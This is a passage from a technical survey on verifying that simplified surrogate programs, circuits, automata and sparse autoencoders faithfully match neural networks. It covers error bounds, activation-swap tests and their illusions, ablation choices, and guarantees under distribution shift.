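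Two surrogates with similar block errors can also affect the final output differently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which measures how closely a substitute copies one layer's output, from replacement, which measures how well the whole altered model copies the original's predictions. Earlier researchers preferred transcoders to a rival method partly because transcoders disturbed the model's predictions less at a similar reconstruction error.

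Block errors can also make a surrogate look worse than it is. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple parts without training those parts to reproduce the network's internal activations. They argue that a perfect copy of the activations would include noise that has no effect on the model's performance. An error in a direction that all the later layers ignore is harmless, but it adds to the distance between activations like any other error.

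Measuring the final output avoids these problems. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replaced all 32 feed-forward layers of an image generator that runs its 16 layers four times for each picture. Small block errors could compound into a visibly different picture, so the researchers compared finished images for 512 prompts and found them qualitatively the same but not identical. That is enough for studying how the generator works, but a certificate would need a numerical tolerance.

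### When the states are discrete

Errors need not grow at all when the program has discrete states. Suppose a recurrent network moves from hidden state h to f(h, a) when it reads the symbol a, and the program moves from state q to δ(q, a). An abstraction map α assigns a program state to each hidden state. The step commutes if

α(f(h, a)) = δ(α(h), a).

On the left, the network takes its step and then we translate the result, while on the right, we translate first and then the program takes its step. For the binary adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted, α could map the hidden state to the carry. The step commutes if α maps the network's next hidden state to the same carry that the program computes from the current carry and the next two input bits.

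Suppose the network's initial hidden state translates to the program's initial state. If the first step commutes, the states still correspond after one symbol. If the second step also commutes, they correspond after two symbols, and so on to the end of the input. The outputs then agree if the readout matches, meaning that the network produces the same output from its last hidden state as the program does from the corresponding state.

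N and P can therefore disagree only if at least one step fails to commute or the readout fails. Let p₁, ..., p_T be the probabilities that each of T steps fails on a random input, and let r be the probability that the readout fails. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

d(N, P) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_T + r.

This is called a union bound, and it holds even if failures tend to occur together. It contains no Lipschitz constants because the abstraction map discards small differences. An error that leaves the hidden state in the same cluster doesn't change the program state, and if it later pushes the network into the wrong cluster, the bound counts that as one failed step.

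Researchers sometimes measure only whether they can read the program's state from the network. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained about 500 recurrent networks to recognise patterns in strings, then tried to decode the states of the smallest matching automaton from the networks' hidden states. They often had to merge some of the automaton's states to decode them accurately. Because a merged state can be right even when the underlying state is wrong, they also defined transitional accuracy, the share of steps on which the network's transition matches the automaton's after merging.

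Merging states makes decoding easier, and with only one state left, decoding is always perfect. Every step also commutes, because every transition leads to that state. The map fails only at the readout, where a single state gives the same answer for strings the network accepts and strings it rejects. A perfect score on the steps is therefore worthless as a certificate unless the readout is checked too.

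### A run of 100 steps

Suppose inputs are 100 symbols long and the auditor wants to limit disagreement to 1%. To guarantee this with the union bound, the failure rates of the 100 steps and the readout must add up to no more than 1%, which allows about one failure in 10,000 per step. A transitional accuracy of 99% allows an average of one failed step per run, so the bound on disagreement reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

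The auditor can treat each complete run as one trial that fails if any step or the readout fails. As with random comparison, 299 independent runs without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that N and P disagree on at most 1% of runs, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. Comparing only the final outputs of N and P takes the same number of runs and doesn't require an abstraction map or access to the hidden states.

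Steps in the same run can fail together, so the 299 runs should not be counted as 29,900 independent steps. Suppose that on 1% of inputs, some pattern at the start makes every later step fail. The average failure rate per step is then about 1%, but there is still a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 299 runs. An auditor who applied the formula for independent samples to 29,900 clean steps would report an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate, which is a hundred times too low.

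Sampling steps independently takes more computation. For each step, the auditor must draw a new input, run the network up to a random position and check only the step there. To bound the average failure rate at one in 10,000, the auditor needs 29,956 such samples. Reaching a random position takes 50.5 steps on average, so the total is about 1.5 million network steps, fifty times as many as in the 299 runs.

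The step check is also stricter than comparing outputs. If a network that computes parity makes two wrong switches, the errors cancel and the output is right, but both steps fail the check. A surrogate whose outputs all match the network's can also fail because the abstraction map was poorly chosen.

### Finding the fault

The extra work does help when N and P disagree. The auditor can translate the network's hidden state after every symbol and look for the first step that fails. Whoever wrote P then knows which transition to examine.

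Suppose the network in the 20-bit example reads its input one bit at a time, and the surrogate keeps a running parity of its five chosen bits. The network might store the wrong parity after the tenth bit if the first ten bits are all 1. Only the tenth step would then fail, on one run in 1,024. The auditor would still need 3,067 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but the first one seen would identify the tenth step. The network might instead keep the correct parity throughout, separately store the fact that the first ten bits were all 1, and flip its answer at the end. Under a map that reads only the parity, all 20 steps would commute on every input, and the fault would appear only in the readout.

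Block checks can similarly help locate problems. In *BlockCert*, block 15 had its lowest coverage, about 91%, on a prompt with a cluster of phrases likely to trigger safety behaviour. The errors were concentrated on a few tokens, and replacing the block hardly changed the loss on any of the stress prompts. A single score for the whole model would not have shown either fact.

### Exploring states instead of inputs

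Step checks can save a lot of work if many inputs lead to exactly the same hidden state. The network's later behaviour depends only on that state and the remaining symbols, so the auditor has to explore each state only once. Van Rossem and Saxe use this principle to extract automata.

In the 20-bit example, suppose the hidden state records only the parity and whether the first ten bits have all been 1 so far. Then at most four hidden states are possible after any given number of bits. An auditor who starts from the initial state and tries both bits from every state reached can cover all 1,048,576 inputs in fewer than 150 network steps. The 3,067 random runs take 61,340 steps and still leave a 5% chance of missing the fault. The lower bound on black-box queries doesn't apply to this method, because the auditor has to see the hidden states.

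If the hidden states never coincide, the number to explore can double with every bit. In 1996, Omlin and Giles grouped nearby states instead. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) explains that they divided the space of hidden states into regions, treated each region as one state of the automaton, and determined each region's transitions from a single sample. This keeps the automaton small, but other hidden states in the region may behave differently. In the 20-bit example, regions based only on parity would group the state that remembers ten 1s with ordinary states, and one sample per region could easily miss it.

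A small enough Lipschitz bound can close this gap. Suppose each program state has a central hidden state, and on every input symbol the network takes each centre to within ε of the correct next centre. Suppose also that the network's step is L-Lipschitz within a distance r of each centre. A hidden state within r of its centre then moves to within Lr + ε of the next one. If Lr + ε is no more than r, a hidden state that starts within r of its centre stays within r of the correct centre at every later step, however long the input is. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, a radius of 0.002 is enough.

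For a two-state parity program, the auditor would need to check only four transitions between centres, but would also have to prove the Lipschitz bound and show that the readout is constant within each region. If L is 1 or more and ε is positive, no radius satisfies the condition, and small errors may eventually carry the network into the wrong state.

### Applying the result to longer inputs

A recurrent network uses the same step at every position, so a check of its transitions can apply to inputs longer than any tested. Van Rossem and Saxe trained networks on short strings and found that the error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 bits. They explain that hidden states merge during training, which eventually reduces the network to a finite automaton.

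They add that the learned automaton must match the task if the training data contain every string up to a length equal to the number of states the task requires. That length is too short if the learned automaton has more states than the task requires. For parity, which needs two states, such an automaton could be right on every string of up to two bits and wrong on some string of three. It is safer to run the extracted automaton and the surrogate side by side and follow every reachable pair of states. If one has 30 states and the other has two, there are at most 60 pairs to check, and the result covers strings of every length.

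This reasoning works only if the network's states coincide exactly or stay within regions where the auditor has proved how they behave. Statistical evidence from short runs is much harder to extend to long ones. If the failure rate is one in 10,000 per step, the chance of any failure is at most 1% over 100 steps, but the limit for 10,000 steps is 100%. These limits also assume that later steps fail no more often than the ones the auditor tested. A network that keeps a running total in a continuous variable may work perfectly for 100 symbols and fail once the total exceeds any reached in training.

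## Checking internal variables by swapping activations

A step check translates the network's hidden state into the program's state. It can't show that the network uses a decoded value, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. An auditor with white-box access can test this by changing that value in the network and checking whether the output changes as the program predicts.

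### Copying a value from another run

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The program first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Suppose the auditor suspects that a group of neurons, L, holds S. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

1. Run N on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L.
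2. Run N on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L with the recorded activations.
3. Make the same change in the program. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, so P outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Check whether N also outputs 12.

Without the swap, N outputs 6. After the swap, it still outputs 6 if L has no effect, and it outputs 15 if L already holds the total of all three digits. The program predicts 12, but a network that stored y + z at L would also output 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, so this pair of inputs can't distinguish the two. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the program still predicts 12, while that network would output 15.

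The 1,000 possible inputs form a million pairs of base and source. If N and P agree on all of them, and also when the auditor swaps z or both values, P is a constructive abstraction of N, which is the exact form of causal abstraction. The pairs include those in which base and source are identical and the swap changes nothing, so N and P must also agree on every ordinary input. Agreement also requires L to carry x + y and the later layers to combine it with z as the program does. L may contain other information, as long as that information doesn't affect the output.

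Checking every swap is feasible only for tiny domains. *Causal Abstraction* includes a handmade network that receives four shapes, each of one of three kinds. It outputs true if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Its 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs, or 531,441 combinations if two variables take their values from different sources. The 20-bit example has about 1.1 trillion pairs.

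People therefore estimate the proportion of swaps on which N and P agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy. This accuracy depends on how they choose the swaps. In the shapes task, the first two shapes match on a third of random inputs, so base and source have the same value of this variable in 5/9 of random pairs. For those pairs, the program predicts that the swap won't change the output, so a group of neurons with no effect scores 56%. Reporting accuracy separately for swaps that should change the output would avoid this problem.

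### A flexible enough map fits any program

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. One or more of these coordinates should hold the variable. Researchers swap those coordinates, then apply the inverse to return to ordinary activations. In distributed alignment search, they train the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the program's predictions. The alignment map then forms part of the abstraction map.

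Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the program's variables.
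- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every program that solves the task passes every swap that uses values from real inputs. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a complicated map can compute from them any variable the program might use. After the swap, the inverse map can produce activations that make the network give the predicted output. For example, a program that adds x and y first and one that adds y and z first would both pass on the same network.

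The theorem doesn't cover the recurrent networks of van Rossem and Saxe in which different inputs lead to identical hidden states. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption at the start of training, if one ignores rounding.

They also tested how far this holds for maps that people can train in practice. One task was a version of the shapes problem with vectors, which a small three-layer network solved with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, swaps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored the variables. But with a ten-layer non-linear map, swaps were nearly perfectly accurate at every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

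The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The program stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested this program on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps achieved perfect swap accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but swap accuracy with an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start.

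### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that the problem can remain even if we allow only linear maps, a restriction based on the assumption that networks represent variables as directions in activation space. They describe a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

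Let a be −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and let b be negative for singular verbs and positive for plural ones. We can define new coordinates u = a and v = b − a, so that b = u + v. A sentence about one man has a = −1 and b = −1, so u = −1 and v = 0. If we copy in u = 1 from a sentence about one woman, b becomes 1 and the model switches from "is" to "are". The swap suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, even though the neuron that records gender isn't connected to anything.

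Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs into two clusters, another controls the output, and the clusters are tight enough. If the clusters are at least s apart and the largest move needed to change the output is m, the map has to magnify differences by m/s. If the spread within a cluster is w, swaps between inputs in the same cluster move the output coordinate by up to w·m/s. That shift must be smaller than the smallest distance between an activation and the threshold at which the output changes. They also prove a similar theorem, under stricter conditions, for rotations, the usual choice of linear map.

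The experiments used maps that were rotations followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. On Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender determine whether the verb was singular or plural on held-out sentences. On Llama-3.1-8B, the target was the carry in two-digit addition, which an interpretability benchmark had treated as a plausible internal variable. The model completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91. If the auditor copies "no carry" from 18 + 11, the program predicts 81. Rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

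To examine what the map had found, the researchers moved activations around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the same direction could both separate the cases and change the answer. Removing the plane from Llama left its accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% intact and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Llama therefore hardly needs the supposed carry variable to add, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

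Makelov and colleagues had already described a related illusion in 2024, in which one of the directions has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along such directions, so using them isn't always a mistake. That defence doesn't apply to the gender example, because English verbs don't agree with the gender of their subjects.

### Replacing everything outside a circuit

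When the surrogate is a circuit, auditors usually leave its components alone and replace, or ablate, the signals from the rest of the network. If the circuit still does the task, they conclude that the rest was unnecessary. The result depends on what replaces each signal. Common choices are zero, the signal's average value, and its value on another prompt (resampling).

Gao and colleagues pruned their weight-sparse transformers by freezing every node outside the circuit at its mean activation over the training data. At any given task loss, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task.

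Even so, they say that the circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Chan and colleagues proposed this stricter test in 2022. It has two requirements:

- If the explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, exchanging them must not affect performance.
- If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it normally takes must not affect performance.

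To test the first requirement, Gao and colleagues forced each node in a circuit to take only two values. This worked for some tasks but not others. One node in the bracket-counting circuit has three meaningful values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second requirement because it tries only one value for each irrelevant node. In early experiments, the second requirement, even on its own, was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

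Mean ablation can hide the network's errors in the 20-bit example. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when the first ten bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise, and the network flips its answer if the neuron's value exceeds 1/2. The neuron's mean is 1/1,024, so replacing its value with the mean prevents the flip. The remaining circuit computes the parity correctly on every input, including the 1,024 on which the full network is wrong. Resampling would occasionally set the neuron to 1 and cause the flip.

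Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. They also found that swapping activations between paired prompts can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Swapping can't reveal the components that copy the name, because their activations are the same in both prompts.

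### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Replacing signals also changes the inputs to the components that remain. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this can make a worse circuit look better. They compared pairs of same-sized circuits on 14 tasks. Four tasks used pretrained language models with previously studied circuits, and ten used small models with known computations.

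For each circuit, they used 100 prompts to calculate a faithfulness score, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They then used 100 other prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for a task about years, how often its answer was valid. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

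Exchanging some of a known circuit's components for others produced the alternative circuits. With resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of these alternatives on the language-model tasks. On the task about years, replacing activations with zeros instead of resampled values raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than choosing at random. In those misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

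The score also misranked circuits from four automatic discovery methods. With resampling, it misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs on the language-model tasks, depending on the method. These errors mattered less in practice than the rates suggest, because the circuit ranked higher was on average only one or two percentage points worse. With 100 test prompts, some of those differences may be noise. Using a different score didn't solve the problem, and in 1,354 comparisons all three scores tested ranked the worse circuit higher.

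To find the cause, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs whose order stayed wrong on new prompts, and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so some corrections could have happened by chance, but they counted a correction only if it also held on the new prompts. This is good evidence that the replacements caused many of the errors. Restoring signals doesn't provide a better score, though, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit can't compute.

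Their measure of behaviour also uses resampling and is based only on answers. A circuit can score well on it without being the mechanism the full model uses.

### How much restricting the map helps

Swap tests are somewhat more informative if the auditor restricts the map and tests it on pairs not used to train it. In the 2025 experiments, the accuracy of linear maps on the largest Pythia model roughly followed the model's progress on the task, while complex maps scored almost perfectly throughout. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned non-linear map failed on the new names. An ordinary held-out set with familiar names had not revealed this problem.

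These precautions reduce but do not remove the risk of a false match. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. The parasite features of 2026 also passed held-out tests. An auditor who finds a promising variable should therefore check whether removing it damages the model, and whether the direction that separates the inputs also controls the output.

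It is safest to fix each variable's location in the network before testing. If a surrogate's author names particular neurons, as Gao and colleagues do, there is no trained map that could supply computation missing from the network. The author may still have chosen those neurons because they gave good results on the test prompts, so the auditor needs new prompts.

### What sampled swaps can bound

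If the auditor fixes the map, then draws 299 independent pairs of base and source and finds no failures, the formula for random comparison gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of swaps from that distribution fail. The 9,900 ordered pairs of 100 different prompts are not independent tests, since a single unusual prompt appears in 198 of them.

Limiting how often swaps fail does not limit how often the network and program disagree. The untrained Pythia models passed every swap but could not do the task, so they often disagreed with the program meant to describe them on ordinary inputs. Swaps can also fail when the network and program always agree. A network that starts by adding y and z agrees with the three-digit program on all 1,000 inputs, but 93.3% of random swaps fail if the auditor tests the neurons that hold y + z as though they held x + y.

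Even when the two rates are equal, swapping takes twice as many runs of N as direct comparison. Suppose the network in the 20-bit example stores the correct parity in one place and the trigger in another. Swapping the parity then fails only if the base input starts with ten 1s, which happens once in 1,024 swaps on average. The auditor needs 3,067 swaps for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and each swap requires one run on the source and another on the base. Direct comparison needs only 3,067 runs, and finding no disagreements gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate.

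## When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

A bank might check a surrogate of its loan-scoring network on last year's applications and then use the surrogate on this year's. A certificate based on random samples covers only the distribution D they were drawn from. If deployment inputs come from another distribution, D′, the surrogate can disagree with the network much more often, and the auditor has to work out how much of the certificate still holds.

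### Carrying a bound from one distribution to another

Let S be the set of inputs on which N and P disagree, and suppose the auditor has shown that D(S), its probability in testing, is at most ε. If no input is more than B times likelier in deployment than in testing, then

D′(S) = Σ D′(x) ≤ Σ B · D(x) = B · D(S) ≤ Bε, summing over the inputs x in S.

Another bound uses the total variation distance (TV) between D and D′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. S is one such set, so D′(S) is at most ε + TV.

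Suppose every deployment input in the 20-bit example begins with ten 1s and the other ten bits are random. Each of these 1,024 strings has probability 1/1,024 in deployment and 1/1,048,576 in testing, so B is 1,024 and Bε is 1. The strings make up all deployment inputs but only 1/1,024 of test inputs, so TV is 1,023/1,024 and ε + TV is also 1. Both bounds equal the actual disagreement rate, because N and P disagree on every deployment input.

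With other shifts, one bound can be far better than the other. If the first bit of every deployment input is 1 and the rest are random, B is 2 and TV is 1/2. The first bound gives 2/1,024, which is exactly right, while the second gives just over 1/2. If instead 1% of deployment inputs are one particular string and the rest are uniformly random, B is over 10,000 and the first bound is useless. TV is just under 1%, so the second bound gives about 1.1%.

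An auditor can also combine the two ideas. For any chosen B, the disagreement rate in deployment is at most Bε + β, where β is the share of deployment inputs that are more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing. More testing reduces only the first term. Keeping that term to 1/1,024 with B = 10 takes about 30,700 clean samples instead of 3,067.

If deployment includes inputs that testing could never produce, no finite B covers them. We could change N's output on every one of those inputs without altering any test result, so the program might match N on all of them or on none. If such inputs make up 5% of deployment, the tests alone cannot bring the limit on disagreement below 5%, and if they make up all of it, the tests set no limit. This happens whenever someone tests a program on strings of up to 150 characters and then runs it on longer ones. Limiting disagreement on the untested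 inputs requires knowledge of how N works, such as a proof that a recurrent network behaves as a finite automaton.

Many test inputs can also be ones that never occur in deployment. Burger added random noise to records from a census dataset, as some explanation methods do, and found that about 73% of the generated records broke physical constraints, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. If only 27% of test inputs are possible in deployment, B is at least 1/0.27, or 3.7, so the first bound is at least 3.7 times weaker than the certificate appears to be.

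### Testing again on deployment inputs

It is hard to measure from samples how far apart two distributions are. Suppose D is uniform over all 200-bit strings and D′ is uniform over a randomly chosen half of them, so their total variation distance (TV) is 1/2. Until a string repeats, samples from D′ look exactly like samples from D, and the first repeat takes around 2¹⁰⁰ draws.

An auditor who can still run N can compare it with P on 3,067 fresh deployment inputs. This gives the same guarantee for D′ as the original test gave for D, and the auditor doesn't need to know D′ or measure its distance from D. Distribution-free testers offer this kind of guarantee, which holds for whatever distribution supplies the samples but does not transfer to another.

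In Fleming and Yoshida's linearity tester, only the later comparisons, at points drawn from the test distribution D, depend on the distribution. If the function f departs from linearity only on inputs that D never produces, f can still pass, even if those are the only inputs that occur in deployment. To certify f for the deployment distribution D′, the auditor has to repeat the comparisons on samples from D′, but not the opening checks.

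If only the mix of inputs is likely to change, reporting a disagreement rate for each group lets the auditor reweight the rates for the new mix. Suppose a loan surrogate disagrees with its network on 0.1% of salaried applicants and 2% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed share rises from 5% to 40%, the overall rate rises from about 0.2% to 0.86%. This assumes that the distribution of applicants within each group stays the same, which is weaker than assuming that D is unchanged but can still be wrong.

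### Checking for a harmful shift without running the network

Sometimes nobody can run N on the deployment inputs, perhaps because its owner has withdrawn it. The auditor then has N's answers on test inputs and a collection of deployment inputs without answers. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied this problem for learning in general. Applied to extraction, their algorithm either rejects the deployment inputs or returns a surrogate, with two guarantees that each hold with high probability:

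- Soundness: if it accepts, the surrogate disagrees with N on at most a fraction ε of D′.
- Completeness: if D′ is the same as D, it accepts.

They assume nothing about D′, but they require N to belong to a known class of functions and D to have a known form, such as uniformly random bits.

A decision tree on random bits shows how this can work. Suppose N is equivalent to a tree with s leaves, and we cut off every path after k tests. A random input follows any given path of k tests with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it reaches a cut with probability at most s/2ᵏ. Putting 0 at every cut gives a lower bound on N, and putting 1 there gives an upper bound. Both bounds are polynomials of degree at most k, and they hold on every input, including those in deployment. The only danger is that deployment inputs reach the cuts more often, where the bounds are 0 and 1 and so don't determine N's output.

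The average of a polynomial depends only on the averages of products of input variables, which are called moments. The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree at most 2k. So if the moments up to that degree are nearly the same in D and D′, the gap between the enclosing polynomials stays small. A polynomial fitted to N's answers on test inputs then stays accurate in deployment. The algorithm estimates the moments from the deployment inputs and rejects if any moment differs too much from its value in D.

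This check rejects only some differences between D and D′. If every deployment input begins with ten 1s, the averages of those bits are 1 instead of 1/2, and the check should reject after a few samples. If every deployment input contains an even number of 1s but is otherwise random, half of all strings never occur, but every moment that involves fewer than all 20 bits is unchanged, so a check that uses only those moments accepts. Accepting is correct in the 20-bit example because the trigger depends on ten bits and still occurs once in 1,024 inputs.

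*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to functions with numerical outputs, including some neural networks. The table gives its result for one kind of network and several results from the 2023 paper, where d is the number of inputs.

| Class that contains N | Test distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a weighted sum | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
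| Decision tree of size s | Uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Intersection of ℓ thresholds | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Sigmoid network with one hidden layer | Bounded, with a technical condition | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Monotone function | Uniform bits | At least 2^Ω(d) |

The last row is a case where certification is provably hard. If a bank knows only that a better payment record never hurts an applicant, it can't certify a shift efficiently. Ordinary learning of such monotone functions takes much less time than certifying a shift.

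Even the efficient cases can be impractical. For a tree with 32 leaves, 200 input bits and a 1% chance of reaching a cut, k is 12, and there are over 6 × 10¹⁸ products of up to 12 bits. The polynomial the algorithm returns can also have that many terms, which is too many for anyone to read.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for an auditor who already has a readable P. The low-degree moments must match between the test and deployment inputs, and so must the averages of the same products multiplied by P's output. If they do, and N belongs to the assumed class, P's disagreement rate with N in deployment is at most slightly above its rate in testing. The auditor needs to run only P on the deployment inputs, but still has to compare many averages.

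### When the assumption about the network is wrong

If N does not belong to the assumed class, the guarantee weakens by an amount called λ. For each function in the class, we add its rates of disagreement with N in testing and in deployment, and λ is the smallest such total. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

The 20-bit example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every deployment input begins with ten 1s, and the auditor wrongly assumes that N is a parity. N gives the opposite answer to P on all of these inputs. Since their first bit is always 1, adding it to P's output flips the answer, and the resulting function is another parity. This parity matches N on every deployment input but disagrees with it on 511/1,024 of test inputs. No parity has a smaller sum of disagreement rates on deployment and test inputs, so λ is 511/1,024.

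*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) states the standard bound as the sum of P's disagreement rate in testing (here 1/1,024), λ, and the discrepancy. The discrepancy is the largest increase from testing to deployment in how often P disagrees with any one function in the class. P disagrees with the other parity on half of test inputs and all deployment inputs, so the discrepancy is 512/1,024. The three terms add up to exactly 1, P's true disagreement rate in deployment.

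The auditor can measure the discrepancy by running only P, but Stavropoulos notes that λ generally can't be estimated without the right answers in deployment. An auditor who assumed λ was zero would report a limit of just over 50% for a surrogate that is always wrong. The auditor could discover the problem by running N on deployment inputs, but that would make the method unnecessary.

Some later algorithms reject individual inputs instead of the whole deployment set. The 2026 filtering method may reject a small, stated share of test inputs and must be accurate on the deployment inputs it accepts. The functions it handles include rule sets that output 1 when at least one of s rules applies, where each rule is a list of conditions on input bits. For a constant error rate, it runs in time d^O(log² s), compared with d^Õ(√s) for the best earlier method.

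Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting individual inputs and rejecting the whole set are equally hard if D can be anything. In that case, an efficient algorithm even for a threshold on a weighted sum would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. But they also give an algorithm that handles thresholds efficiently if it can choose inputs and see the answers before deployment. Black-box access to N allows this, so an auditor who expects to lose access should query N beforehand.

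### Surrogates that match only where people tested them

Experiments confirm that a close match in testing can disappear on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. Each model compares internal vectors to determine which earlier bracket to attend to. The researchers reduced these vectors to a few dimensions, chosen using 1,000 training strings.

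The simplified model, with only four dimensions, made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of test strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the reduction keeps the features that vary most in the sample and loses weaker ones that the model needs on other inputs.

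A surrogate can also do better than the network on new inputs. In one experiment, a surrogate that attended only to the highest-scoring position matched the original network on everything except strings with deeper nesting. On those strings, the original closed about 75% of brackets correctly and the surrogate did slightly better, so someone using the surrogate to predict the original's mistakes would have missed some of them.

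The effect also appeared in some tests of larger models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head left 75% of the model's correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. This percentage did not visibly drop for Java functions with deeper nesting than in training.

Circuits have the same problem, even within what people would call a single task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four common tasks and extracted a circuit for each. In one task, the prompt is a list of which object is in which box, followed by a question about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit extracted from prompts about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, but 27% on prompts about the eighth object.

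In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants tested across three models, each variant's circuit carried over to the other variant. Only one of the two circuits carried over in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. The results depended on the task. Both circuits carried over in all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence.

Extracting the surrogate from a wider range of inputs can help. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit extracted from addition prompts scored −0.17 on the box task, on a scale where 1 means a full match and 0 means no better than removing the whole circuit. A circuit extracted from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But 70% of its connections appeared in only one of the two single-task circuits. It therefore seems to combine two mechanisms, and might not work on a third task.

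### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from those features. If we put the reconstruction back into the model, the altered model acts as a surrogate for the original. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use this surrogate to derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss. The limit is the sum of four terms:

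- the surrogate's measured loss
- the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction
- a penalty for inputs that need features not seen during calibration
- an allowance for sampling error

The limit counts as informative if it is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the limit computed from 10,000 sequences was 7.9 bits per token, compared with 17.0 for the uniform model.

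This is a low standard for a surrogate. At layer 30, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's only 67% of the time. At layer 20, the limit was still informative with 450,000 sequences, at 12.6 bits, but the two models' top tokens matched only 36% of the time. The certificate limits the original model's loss, not its disagreement with the surrogate. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing the original directly gives a tighter limit on its loss, though it gives no information about the autoencoder.

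The certificate was also tested on altered text, with 70,000 sequences for each condition. It stayed informative when 15% of tokens were replaced with random ones, but not when every token was random. The set of features seen during calibration stayed the same, but the losses were measured again for each kind of text. The results are therefore three separate certificates, and the experiment did not test whether the one for clean text predicts the others.

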